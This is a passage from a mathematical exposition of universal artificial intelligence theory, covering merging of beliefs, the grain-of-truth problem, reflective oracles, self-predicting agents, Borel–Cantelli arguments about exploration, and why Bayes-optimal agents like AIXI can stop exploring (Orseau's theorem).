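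The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also applies to the policy of always pulling arm 2, where it guarantees convergence on almost every history that policy produces. But the agent only pulls arm 1, so its actual history has probability zero under that policy, and the guarantee does not cover it.

A short calculation makes the dependence on exploration explicit. Consider the event that the agent takes action a at step t and receives percept e. The truth gives it probability π(a | h) · μ(e | h, a), and the beliefs give it π(a | h) · ξ(e | h, a). These two numbers differ by at most D_t, and dividing by π(a | h) gives

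|ξ(e | h, a) − μ(e | h, a)| ≤ D_t / π(a | h)

If the agent chooses between two arms by tossing a fair coin, its error about either arm is at most 2D_t, which tends to zero. If it tries an arm with probability 1/t, the bound becomes t·D_t, and merging alone does not ensure that this tends to zero. If it never tries the arm, there is no bound.

The probabilities of the steps in a plan multiply, so an agent that takes each required action with probability 1/10 follows a given 44-step plan with probability 10^−44. The error about that plan still vanishes in the limit, but the bound is useless for any realistic length of time. On-policy learning covers every alternative only if the agent keeps trying them all, and a reward-maximizing agent may have no incentive to do so.

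### Merging over the near future

Strong merging requires agreement about the entire infinite future, which is much more than an agent that discounts geometrically needs. Q merges weakly with P if, for every fixed number d, the difference between their forecasts of the next d steps tends to zero with P-probability one. Q merges almost weakly with P if the running average of this difference tends to zero, which allows bad forecasts at a vanishing fraction of steps.

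The ratio Q/P along the true sequence again determines which kind of merging one can prove. In the table below, the condition for weak merging comes from Kalai and Lehrer, and the condition for almost weak merging comes from Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky. Leike connects all three kinds of merging to the value of the agent's own policy.

| Kind of merging | Sufficient condition on Q/P, with P-probability one | Error in the agent's estimate of its own value |
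|---|---|---|
| Strong | The ratio has a positive limit | Tends to zero under any discounting |
| Weak | The factor by which the ratio changes at each step tends to 1 | Tends to zero if the effective horizon is bounded |
| Almost weak | The ratio falls more slowly than exponentially | Its running average tends to zero if the effective horizon is bounded |

With γ = 0.9, if the agent's forecast of the next 44 steps is nearly right, its value estimate is off by little more than 0.01 or 0.02. If the effective horizon grows over time, as it does with γ_t = 1/t², an accurate forecast of any fixed number of steps covers a shrinking share of the remaining discount weight.

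Laplace's rule shows the difference between strong and weak merging. After k ones in n tosses, it gives probability (k+1)/(n+2) that the next toss will be a one. This prediction tends to the true bias of any coin, so the rule merges weakly with every coin. No distribution can merge strongly with every coin. By the converse theorem, such a distribution would have to give positive probability, for every bias r, to the event that the share of ones tends to r. These events are mutually exclusive and uncountably many, but at most countably many mutually exclusive events can have positive probability.

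Almost weak merging is weaker still. Suppose the true sequence consists only of ones, and the agent predicts a one with probability 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it predicts a one with probability 1/2. The ratio Q/P halves at each of those steps, so after t steps it is roughly 1/t, which is slower than exponential decay. The forecast is badly wrong infinitely often, but only eleven times by step 1,024. If every one in the sequence brings a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent underestimates its value by at least 0.05 just before each of these steps, but the average error tends to zero.

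### A coin of incomputable bias

These weaker notions make it possible to predict some environments outside the class. Leike's example is a coin that shows 1 with probability r, a number that no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The universal mixture contains only computable hypotheses, so it does not include this coin.

Strong merging fails. Suppose the squared differences between some computable hypothesis's predictions and r had a finite sum. Then only finitely many predictions could miss r by more than any given margin, and the median of a long enough run of predictions would approximate r. That would make r computable, which it is not. (If the predictions depend on earlier tosses, a majority vote over the possible toss sequences replaces the single run.) The sum is therefore infinite for every computable hypothesis, so by the criterion for dependent observations each hypothesis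 is singular to the true coin, and so is their mixture.

Prediction still succeeds because the mixture contains a coin for every rational bias q, and some of these biases are arbitrarily close to the true bias r. If r is near 0.3 and q differs from it by 0.001, the rational coin's log-likelihood falls behind the true coin's by an average of about 0.0000024 per toss. A closer q makes this gap smaller. The mixture's likelihood relative to the truth therefore falls more slowly than any exponential rate, which gives almost weak merging. If the coin determines the payouts of a slot machine's arm, an agent that keeps pulling the arm estimates its value correctly on average in the long run, provided the agent's effective horizon is bounded.

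A related result holds for the speed prior, a computable alternative to the universal mixture that penalizes hypotheses for long running times. The speed prior merges almost weakly with every distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time. In such environments, an agent that uses it also learns the value of its own policy on average, again with a bounded effective horizon.

### Environments that contain other learners

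Computable hypotheses can approximate the incomputable coin arbitrarily well, but another learning agent can be a much harder case. AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI need not belong to the class of computable environments in the first one's prior. Using a larger class does not automatically help, because an agent that is Bayes-optimal for the larger class usually needs more computing power than the environments in it.

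The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for beliefs over that class. It arose from Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem about infinitely repeated games. In the theorem, each player knows its own payoffs, sees the others' moves, and acts optimally given its beliefs about their policies. If everyone's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

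Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a small example. Each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The policy class contains every policy that cooperates until some chosen step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Once anyone has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so defection is the best reply. Before that, the best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon. This reply is also in the class, so the class contains a grain of truth. Two such players either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

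The example can fail if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply may then be to cooperate again after a defection, in the hope of restoring cooperation, and this would put the Bayes-optimal policy outside the class.

### Reflective oracles

If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, neither program finishes, because each needs the other's output first. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this loop by giving every program access to the same oracle, a device that answers questions about programs. In the simplest version, each question is whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given number p. That program may itself consult the oracle.

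The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it equals p. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because yes would make the program always output 0 and no would make it always output 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer by a fair coin toss, which makes the probability exactly 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers to all queries exists. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to its possible outputs.

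Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein fix one such oracle and take the class of all environments that programs with access to it can compute. This class is countable and contains every computable environment. The Bayesian mixture over the class also belongs to it.

An agent can also use the oracle to compute an optimal policy. To choose between actions α and β, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + V(α) − V(β)), where V is the optimal value after each action. It asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½. The oracle answers yes if α is better and no if β is better. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but either choice is then optimal. An environment that contains other such Bayes-optimal agents is therefore in the class and has positive prior weight. On-policy value convergence holds for each agent, even though the agents it is learning about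 are just as powerful.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct one that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, without indicating how close the current guess is. AIXI is not even limit-computable unless one accepts approximately optimal actions.

### From prediction to equilibrium

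The 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not give a complete proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives one. It constructs a policy that is computable with the oracle and dominates every other such policy. A player can use this policy as a belief about any opponent. The 2025 paper proves that Bayesian players with these beliefs approach ε-Nash play in every computable, infinitely repeated game whose payoffs the players know.

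Matching pennies shows why this is surprising. Two players each pick a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If both played deterministically and had learned to predict each other, each would pick the side that beats the other's choice, which is impossible because only one player can win a round. In the equilibrium of a single round, both players pick each side with probability 1/2. But a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomize, and randomizing is optimal only if both actions have exactly the same value.

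Earlier impossibility results relied on this difficulty. Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a small random real number to each payoff, so exact ties have probability zero. Rational players then stop randomizing and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the mixture's probabilities enough to make the two actions' values exactly equal.

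John Nachbar proved that no class can satisfy four natural conditions together. One condition is that for every randomizing policy, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only picks actions the randomizing policy takes with more than some fixed probability. The oracle class violates this condition because it contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for the action the t-th program would take and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is in the list of programs, so each eventually picks an action that this policy never takes.

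If the players don't know the game, Bayes-optimality is no longer enough to guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct two players of matching pennies whose priors make them expect zero reward forever if they depart from a fixed routine. Both keep to their routines and learn the value of doing so, but they never reach an equilibrium. Agents that use Thompson sampling instead act as if an environment drawn at random from the posterior were the true one. In every computable game, the probability that each such agent's policy is within ε of the best reply tends to 1.

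The weakest assumption is that all players share the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers, so sharing one in effect coordinates the players' beliefs about each other. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents in the real world. They consider it more plausible for a single agent that models itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

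### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its own actions as given and predicts only percepts. An agent that is part of its environment might instead predict its actions like any other events. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct version of this approach, which applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole record of actions and percepts.

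The policy's factors then no longer cancel in Bayes' rule, so the agent's own actions become evidence about its environment. Suppose one hypothesis predicts each of the agent's last ten actions with certainty, another gives each of them probability 1/2, and both predict the percepts equally well. The actions multiply the posterior odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 1,024, and the agent also uses these odds to predict future percepts.

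This can prevent the agent from learning even a simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose percept is always a copy of the last action, either 0 or 1. They show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1. The probability it assigns to the entire record of percepts, given the actions, falls to zero. AIXI's usual mixture includes the copying environment as a hypothesis, so the probability it assigns to the entire record stays above a fixed positive number.

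No program can generate the harmful sequence of actions. If a program could compute the agent's policy, the joint mixture would contain that policy paired with the copying environment, and dominance would ensure convergence. But a policy that maximizes expected reward under the universal mixture may be incomputable, so the guarantee does not cover it. Nobody has shown that an agent following such a policy would choose a harmful sequence.

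Wyeth and Hutter remove the failure in deterministic environments by rescaling the universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1 at every step. Without this small change, they add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. After rescaling, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction continues forever. Whether anything similar holds in stochastic environments is an open problem.

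Reflective oracles avoid the problem because, with a suitable oracle, the agent's own policy belongs to the class over which it forms beliefs about itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply them to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions with a mixture over policies and picks the current action that looks best given those predictions. The existing argument that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's still needs an extra condition on untaken actions, which no one has established for any combination of classes.

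*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) builds a broader theory on self-prediction. Its agents hold beliefs over "universes", each of which describes both the agent's behaviour and its environment. If the true universe has positive prior weight, the agent's joint predictions of actions and percepts converge to the truth. Reflective oracles again ensure that this grain-of-truth condition holds for a class that includes all computable universes.

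These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma above, and each believes that the other will make the same choice with probability p. An agent expects a payoff of ¾p if it cooperates and ¼p + (1 − p) if it defects, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds 2/3. Standard game theory recommends defection at every p, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such correlations follow from a preference for simple hypotheses, since a universe of similar agents has a shorter description than one of dissimilar agents.

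They prove that their agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each policy is nearly the best reply to that agent's own beliefs. This is a weaker condition than being the best reply to the true correlations between agents, because an agent can predict actual play correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. For example, two copies of an agent may defect forever, each convinced that the other would defect even if it cooperated. They predict every move correctly and meet the definition, but each earns only a third of what it would if both cooperated.

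## How often exploration can fail: Borel–Cantelli and related arguments

An agent can stay wrong forever about an action it never takes. Whether it keeps taking the action, and how often those attempts can fail, depend on which events happen infinitely often. The standard tools are the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas, from the early twentieth century, and an extension by Paul Lévy.

### The two lemmas

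Let A_1, A_2, … be events, such as "the agent explores at step t", and let p_t be the probability of A_t.

**First Borel–Cantelli lemma.** If p_1 + p_2 + … is finite, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen.

To prove it, suppose infinitely many of the events happen. Then for every n, at least one happens at step n or later. The probability of that is at most p_n + p_{n+1} + …, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This sum is the tail of a convergent series, so it tends to zero as n grows. The probability that infinitely many of the events happen is at most this sum for every n, so it is zero.

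**Second Borel–Cantelli lemma.** If the events are independent and p_1 + p_2 + … is infinite, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

Here the chance that none of the events happens between steps n and N is the product (1 − p_n)⋯(1 − p_N). Since 1 − x ≤ e^−x, the product is at most e^−(p_n + … + p_N), which tends to zero as N grows. *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* (2020) uses the same inequality to work out how long one has to wait for an event. For example, once the probabilities from step n onwards add up to 5, the chance that none of the events has happened is at most e^−5, or about 0.7%.

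Unlike the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the second requires independence. Suppose an agent draws a single random number U uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start and explores at step t whenever U < 1/t. It explores at step t with probability 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity, but it never explores after step 1/U. If U = 0.03, for example, it last explores at step 33.

### Three exploration schedules

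Now let the agent make a fresh random decision at every step, independently of the past.

**Exploring with probability 1/t.** The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent explores infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this example to explain the key advantage of random policies, which can let the exploration probability go to zero while still exploring infinitely often. The chance of no exploration between steps n + 1 and N is

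n/(n+1) · (n+1)/(n+2) · … · (N−1)/N = n/N

After step 1,000, the agent thus has an even chance of not exploring again by step 2,000, and a 1 in 10 chance of not exploring again by step 10,000. The expected wait for the next exploration is infinite, although the wait itself is finite with probability one. By step one million, the agent has explored about 14 times on average.

**Exploring with probability 1/t² from step 2.** The sum is now about 0.645, so exploration stops after finitely many steps. The agent never explores at all with probability

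(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)⋯ = 1/2

because each factor 1 − 1/t² equals (t−1)(t+1)/t², and all but a few of the terms cancel. The same cancellation gives the chance of any exploration after step n as 1/(n+1). For an agent that has reached step 100, it is 1 in 101.

**Exploring with probability 1/t when the feature is rarely visible.** Suppose that something in the environment shows itself only if the agent explores at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or another power of two. The agent's chances at these steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. By the first lemma it sees the feature only finitely often, and it misses it forever with probability

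1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.289

An agent that explores infinitely often can still miss an event it needs to see. Cohen and colleagues warn of this in their 2020 paper and add that making the exploration probability decay more slowly may not help, since the environment may contain even rarer events. If the agent explores at step t with probability 1/√t, it has only about a 4% chance of never exploring at steps 2, 4, 8, and so on, but that chance is higher for sparser steps.

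A short derivation extends their remark to every schedule, fixed in advance, whose exploration probability tends to zero. For any such schedule, we can choose successive steps at which the probability is at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. If the agent can discover the feature only by exploring at these steps, it misses the feature forever with probability at least 0.289. If the schedule is computable, so are the steps, and the resulting environment therefore belongs to AIXI's class.

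### When the chances depend on the history

An agent rarely explores on a fixed schedule. Its chance of exploring at step t may depend on its posterior, its last reward, or whether an opportunity has come up. Let p_t(h) now be the conditional probability of A_t given the history h before step t. Lévy's extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemmas applies even when the events are not independent. With probability one, infinitely many of the events happen if these probabilities sum to infinity along the agent's history, and only finitely many happen if the sum is finite.

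The infinite case can be proved with a fair game, like the one behind the convergence of likelihood ratios. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 just before step n. At each step t from n onwards, the gambler bets the whole fortune, at fair odds, that A_t won't happen. If A_t happens, the gambler loses everything. Otherwise the fortune is multiplied by 1/(1 − p_t(h)). If none of the events from step n to step t happens, the fortune after step t is at least e^(p_n + … + p_t). So along a history where the chances have an infinite sum and no event happens from step n onwards, the fortune grows without limit, which has probability zero in a fair game. This holds for every n, so with probability 1, infinitely many of the events happen whenever their chances have an infinite sum.

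The finite case reduces to the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves this case by fixing a whole number m and counting an event only if the probabilities up to and including the current one add up to at most m. The expected number of counted events is then at most m, so the actual number is finite with probability one. This holds for every m, and if the probabilities along a history have a finite sum, some m is at least as large as that sum, so every event in that history is counted for that m.

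Sometimes the chance of an event has a useful lower bound only under normal conditions. *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022) proves a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma for this situation. Suppose that when a robot's battery is charged, it tests an instrument at step t with probability at least 1/t, whatever has happened before. If the chance of a flat battery at step t is at most 1/t², the robot still tests the instrument infinitely often, because the chances of a flat battery have a finite sum.

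In a finite Markov decision process, an agent can avoid the problem of the rarely visible feature by basing its exploration probability on how often it has visited each state. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, study an agent that explores with probability c/n on its n-th visit to a state, for a constant c between 0 and 1. Along any history that visits the state infinitely often, the exploration probabilities there add up to c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, however far apart the visits are. By Lévy's extension, the agent therefore tries every action in the state infinitely often, yet it still becomes greedy in the limit, taking the action that currently looks best. If steps 2, 4, 8 and so on formed one recognizable state, this agent would see the hidden feature. When the entire history serves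 as the state, however, no state occurs twice, so the visit count never rises above one and the exploration probability never falls.

Some discoveries require several exploratory actions in a row. An agent that takes each of three necessary actions with probability 1/t completes the sequence with probability about 1/t³, and these probabilities have a finite sum. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) addresses this with an algorithm that explores more often. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other within m + 1 steps, the algorithm explores with probability t^(−1/(m+1)). The probability of m + 1 exploratory steps in a row is then of order 1/t, which is just enough for an infinite sum. For three steps, the exploration probability is t^(−1/3), or 1% at step one million. In a general environment, the necessary sequences may be arbitrarily long,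 so for any exponent of this kind some sequences are too long.

The forum post *a difficulty with density zero exploration* describes a different obstacle, which concerns logical inductors. These procedures assign probabilities to logical sentences as if they were market prices, so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from limited losses. Suppose an inductor's exploration rate decays to zero slowly enough that the rates have an infinite sum. To show that exploration never ends, one can adapt the argument about Lévy's gambler and imagine a trader who keeps selling the sentence "exploration will happen today". If exploration stopped, the trader would collect unlimited money.

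But the argument works only if the trader learns soon enough whether exploration took place. If this information arrives after long delays, a trader who keeps selling may build up unlimited debt, while one who waits for each result may trade too rarely to earn an unlimited amount. The author still expected exploration to continue. A later comment on the post repairs the proof by assuming that, on some subsequence of days, the information arrives within an efficiently computable delay. Exploration then happens infinitely often on that subsequence. An agent in the general reinforcement learning model doesn't have this difficulty because it records its own action at every step.

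### Attempts that keep failing

An agent that explores infinitely often might still fail every time. Suppose it makes a series of attempts, each ending before the next starts, and each with a definite criterion of success, such as getting a payout from a lever within ten pulls. An attempt counts if, when it starts, the mixture ξ assigns a probability of at least p to its success under the agent's policy. An exploration failure is a counted attempt that does not succeed.

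Cohen and colleagues (2020) give the closest argument in the literature. Their agent repeatedly tries something that has a true chance of at least ε of causing a certain event. Each try multiplies the probability that the event has not yet happened by at most 1 − ε, so the probability of infinitely many tries without the event is zero.

The agent does not know the true chance, however, so the following derivation uses the agent's estimate, which may be far too high.

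Let B be the set of infinite histories with infinitely many counted attempts but only finitely many successes. On every history in B, the mixture's success probability at the start of each counted attempt is at least p, so these probabilities have an infinite sum. By Lévy's extension, applied to attempts instead of single steps, ξ^π(B) = 0.

The result ξ^π(B) = 0 concerns only the agent's beliefs, but dominance gives ξ^π(B) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(B), so μ^π(B) = 0 as well. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the same inequality to show that convergence of the posterior under ξ implies convergence under μ.

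So if the agent makes infinitely many attempts, and expects each to succeed with probability at least 10%, infinitely many of them succeed. The strong law of large numbers for martingales gives slightly more. The difference between the number of successes and the sum of the mixture's success probabilities, divided by the number of attempts, tends to zero under ξ^π, and so also under μ^π. So in the long run at least 10% of these attempts succeed.

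The threshold p matters, as an example from Leike and colleagues shows. In their environment, Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one, fails infinitely often and never succeeds. The agent can safely earn 1/2 at every step. In each rival environment ν_k (k = 1, 2, …), a better path opens after step k, but in the true environment it stays closed forever. A failed attempt at step t rules out every ν_k with k ≤ t but none of the later ones.

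For example, suppose that the true environment has prior weight 1/2 and ν_k has prior weight 1/(2k(k+1)). After a failure at step t, the remaining rivals have total posterior weight 1/(t+2). This is 1% after a failure at step 98 and 0.1% after one at step 998. For any fixed threshold p, only finitely many attempts meet it.

### When the true environment is outside the class

The step from ξ to μ needs only absolute continuity. If the two history measures are singular, it can fail completely.

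An agent can choose between two arms. It knows that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. It believes that arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.1 or 0.2, and assigns each hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2. In fact, arm 2 never gives a reward. The agent's estimate for arm 2 starts at 0.15 and falls towards 0.1 as failures accumulate, but it always stays above arm 1's 0.05. A Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs therefore pulls arm 2 forever and never gets a reward.

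The agent's beliefs assign probability zero to an endless run of failures, which is certain in the true environment. The agent cannot detect the mistake from any single percept, because every finite run of failures has positive probability under both hypotheses. After 200 failures, the run has probability below one in a billion under the mixture, but Bayes' rule can only move weight between the agent's hypotheses.

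The problem disappears if the class also includes, with any positive prior weight, the hypothesis that arm 2 never pays. The failures then shift the posterior towards this hypothesis until arm 1 looks better.

### Counting the failures

If the true environment is deterministic, one can put a number on how many failures the agent may suffer. The derivation resembles the earlier bound on wrong predictions. Suppose the agent also follows a deterministic policy. After each exploration failure, the mixture's probability for the whole record has fallen to at most 1 − p times its value before the attempt. Other steps can't raise it. But the true environment gives the record probability 1, so the mixture's probability never falls below w(μ). After n failures, therefore, w(μ) ≤ (1 − p)^n, which gives

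n ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) / −ln(1 − p)

For w(μ) = 2^−20 and p = 0.1, this is 13.863/0.1054 ≈ 131.6, so the agent can have at most 131 failures of this kind in its entire life. Successes in between do not raise the limit, because they can't increase the mixture's probability either.

| Prior weight of the true environment | Most failures, p = 0.5 | Most failures, p = 0.1 | Most failures, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
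| 2^−10 | 10 | 65 | 689 |
| 2^−20 | 20 | 131 | 1,379 |
| 2^−100 | 100 | 657 | 6,896 |

The prior weight limits the number of failures but not their timing. A weight of 2^−20 allows a total of 20 bits. A failure that the agent thought had probability 1/2 uses at least one bit, while a failure at p = 0.1 uses at least 0.15 bits. The agent's policy determines how far apart the failures are, so the last one may come very late.

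The actual number of failures may be well below the bound. Suppose a lever never pays. The agent initially gives this hypothesis a weight of 2^−20 and gives the remaining weight to the hypothesis that the lever pays with probability 1/5. Its estimate of the chance of a payout is above 0.1 before each of the first 63 pulls and below 0.1 from then on. The agent therefore has 63 failures at p = 0.1, about half the bound.

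A stochastic environment has no such absolute limit, since a lever that gives a reward with probability 0.1 can fail 1,000 times in a row. But long runs of failures are unlikely. Under the mixture, the probability that the agent makes n counted attempts and the first n all fail is at most (1 − p)^n. Under the true environment, it is at most (1 − p)^n / w(μ), again by dominance. With the same weight of 2^−20 and p = 0.1, this second bound exceeds 1 up to n = 131, so it is uninformative there. It falls to about 0.00074 at n = 200 and just under one in a million at n = 263.

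### A lower limit on the posterior

The failure bounds protect the agent from false hopes. It also matters whether bad luck can make the agent lose faith in the true environment. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits that risk. If M_t is a nonnegative martingale or supermartingale that starts at 1, then for every c > 0

P(M_t ≥ c at some step t) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose a gambler starts with 1 in a fair or unfavourable game and stops on reaching c. The gambler's expected fortune never exceeds 1, but it is at least c times the probability of having stopped, so that probability is at most 1/c.

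Now let M_t = ξ(h_{<t})/μ(h_{<t}), the likelihood ratio of the mixture to the true environment. By Bayes' rule it equals w(μ)/w(μ | h_{<t}). The posterior on μ is at most δ times its prior exactly when this ratio is at least 1/δ. With c = 1/δ, Ville's inequality gives

μ^π( w(μ | h_{<t}) ≤ δ · w(μ) at some step t ) ≤ δ

For example, if the true environment has prior weight 2^−20, the chance that its posterior ever falls to 2^−30 is at most 1 in 1,024. The bound holds under every policy. Hutter had earlier bounded the chance that the evidence strongly favours a wrong environment at infinitely many steps. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the chance that this happens even once.

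Letting δ tend to zero gives the earlier result that the posterior on μ almost surely does not vanish. Cohen and colleagues prove this as a lemma in their 2019 paper, as one step in showing that their agent is optimal. Ville's inequality also bounds the probability that the posterior ever falls below a given level. In a deterministic environment, the posterior on μ never falls below its prior, because μ gives the record probability 1 and ξ can't give it more.

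In the earlier example of the two-armed bandit and its mirror image, each with prior weight 1/2, we can compare the bound with the exact probability. Suppose the agent pulls only arm 1, so that every blank doubles the odds in favour of the mirror image and every payout halves them. The posterior on the truth falls to 1/9 once blanks outnumber payouts by three. Because a blank is half as likely as a payout, the probability that this ever happens is (1/2)³ = 1/8. The bound is 2/9, since 1/9 is 2/9 of the prior. Ville's inequality gives exactly 1/8 if we apply it to the likelihood ratio of the mirror image to the truth, rather than that of the mixture to the truth.

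### Attempts the agent does not make

All the bounds on failures apply only to attempts that the agent makes, and the set B contains only histories with infinitely many attempts. An agent that never makes an attempt has no failures, so it satisfies every bound above. One example is the earlier agent that always pulls arm 1 and gives arm 2 a 0.3 chance of paying, although arm 2 always pays. An attempt would succeed at once, but nothing in the argument implies that the agent will ever pull arm 2.

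Ville's inequality alone does not make an agent keep exploring either. Suppose an attempt would certainly succeed in the true environment, whose prior weight is 2^−20. With probability at least 99%, the posterior on this environment stays above a hundredth of the prior, so the agent's estimated chance of success never falls below about 1 in 100 million. That bound is enough for an agent that chooses at random according to its posterior. Cohen and colleagues (2020) explain that Thompson sampling selects the true environment infinitely often because its posterior does not go to zero. The probabilities of drawing it therefore have an infinite sum, so Lévy's extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies.

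A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the same chance of success against the reward it would give up by trying. Suppose an attempt forfeits one step's reward of 1/2, and success would raise every later reward from 1/2 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible gain is only nine times the loss. At odds of 1 in 100 million, the expected reward doesn't justify an attempt, and the agent can't improve its estimate of the odds without making one.

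## Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent can settle on the worse of two options forever, because it weighs what it may gain from an uncertain action against the reward it gives up by trying it. Economists have known this since the 1970s and call it incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who repeatedly chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing the demand at each one. Each price is an arm of the bandit, and even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never find out which price is best. Later work extended the analysis to more general sets of actions.

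### Settling on the worse arm

A two-armed bandit shows how this happens. Arm 1 always gives a reward of exactly 1/2, and the agent knows it. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and otherwise 0. The agent considers the two possibilities equally likely and discounts with γ = 0.9. Each 1 from arm 2 doubles the odds that the probability is 2/3, and each 0 halves them, so the agent only needs to track the number of 0s minus the number of 1s.

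Suppose the agent plans to pull arm 2 until the blanks' lead grows by one, and then switch to arm 1 for good. Let τ be the number of pulls this takes, and let φ be the average of 0.9^τ. If arm 2 is good, the next pull is a blank with probability 1/3, and the agent then switches. Otherwise the lead shrinks by one and must then grow by two. So φ = 0.9 · (1/3 + 2/3 · φ²), which gives φ ≈ 0.392. If arm 2 is bad, the same reasoning gives φ ≈ 0.785.

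Compared with arm 1, each pull of a good arm 2 gains an average of 1/6, and each pull of a bad one loses 1/6. If q is the posterior probability that the arm is good, the plan is worthwhile when

q · (1 − 0.392) > (1 − q) · (1 − 0.785)

The odds that arm 2 is good must therefore exceed about 0.354. When blanks lead by one, the odds are 1/2, and the agent keeps pulling arm 2 even though its expected immediate reward is only 4/9. When blanks lead by two, the odds are 1/4, and the agent stops pulling it. Longer plans require higher odds, so they don't change the decision.

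If arm 2 is good, the probability that blanks at some point lead by two is (1/2)² = 1/4. Once that happens, the agent plays arm 1 forever and earns 1/2 per step, when it could average 2/3 on arm 2. Since arm 1 provides no information, the posterior probability that arm 2 is good stays at 1/5. The agent correctly estimates the value of its own policy, as on-policy value convergence requires, but that policy is not the best one.

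With γ = 0.99, the agent gives up on the arm only after seeing five more blanks than rewards, and the chance of abandoning a good arm falls to 1/32. That chance stays positive for every constant discount factor below 1. Still, no other policy does better on average over the two hypotheses. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy has an expected value of about 0.538 at the start, compared with 0.5 for always pulling arm 1 and 0.583 for an agent that already knows which kind of arm it faces.

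### Orseau's theorem

In the bandit, the agent ends up on the worse arm only if it has bad luck, but in some computable environments a Bayes-optimal agent is certain to fail. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In 2010, Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* refuted the conjecture and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and any static prior, one the agent fixes at the start and changes only by Bayes' rule.

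Leike presents a version from Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Suppose the class contains every computable environment, each with positive prior weight. Then, for every Bayes-optimal policy, there is an environment in the class where the policy's value is exactly 1/2 below the optimal value from some step onwards. The policy therefore fails all four definitions of asymptotic optimality.

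The proof starts with a deterministic environment μ in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. An exploratory action at step t starts an expedition during which every reward is 0, whatever the agent does. The agent then returns to its starting point. The expedition lasts for the 1/t-effective horizon, so at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight falls after it. With γ = 0.9, an expedition takes 44 steps at step 100 and 66 steps at step 1,000.

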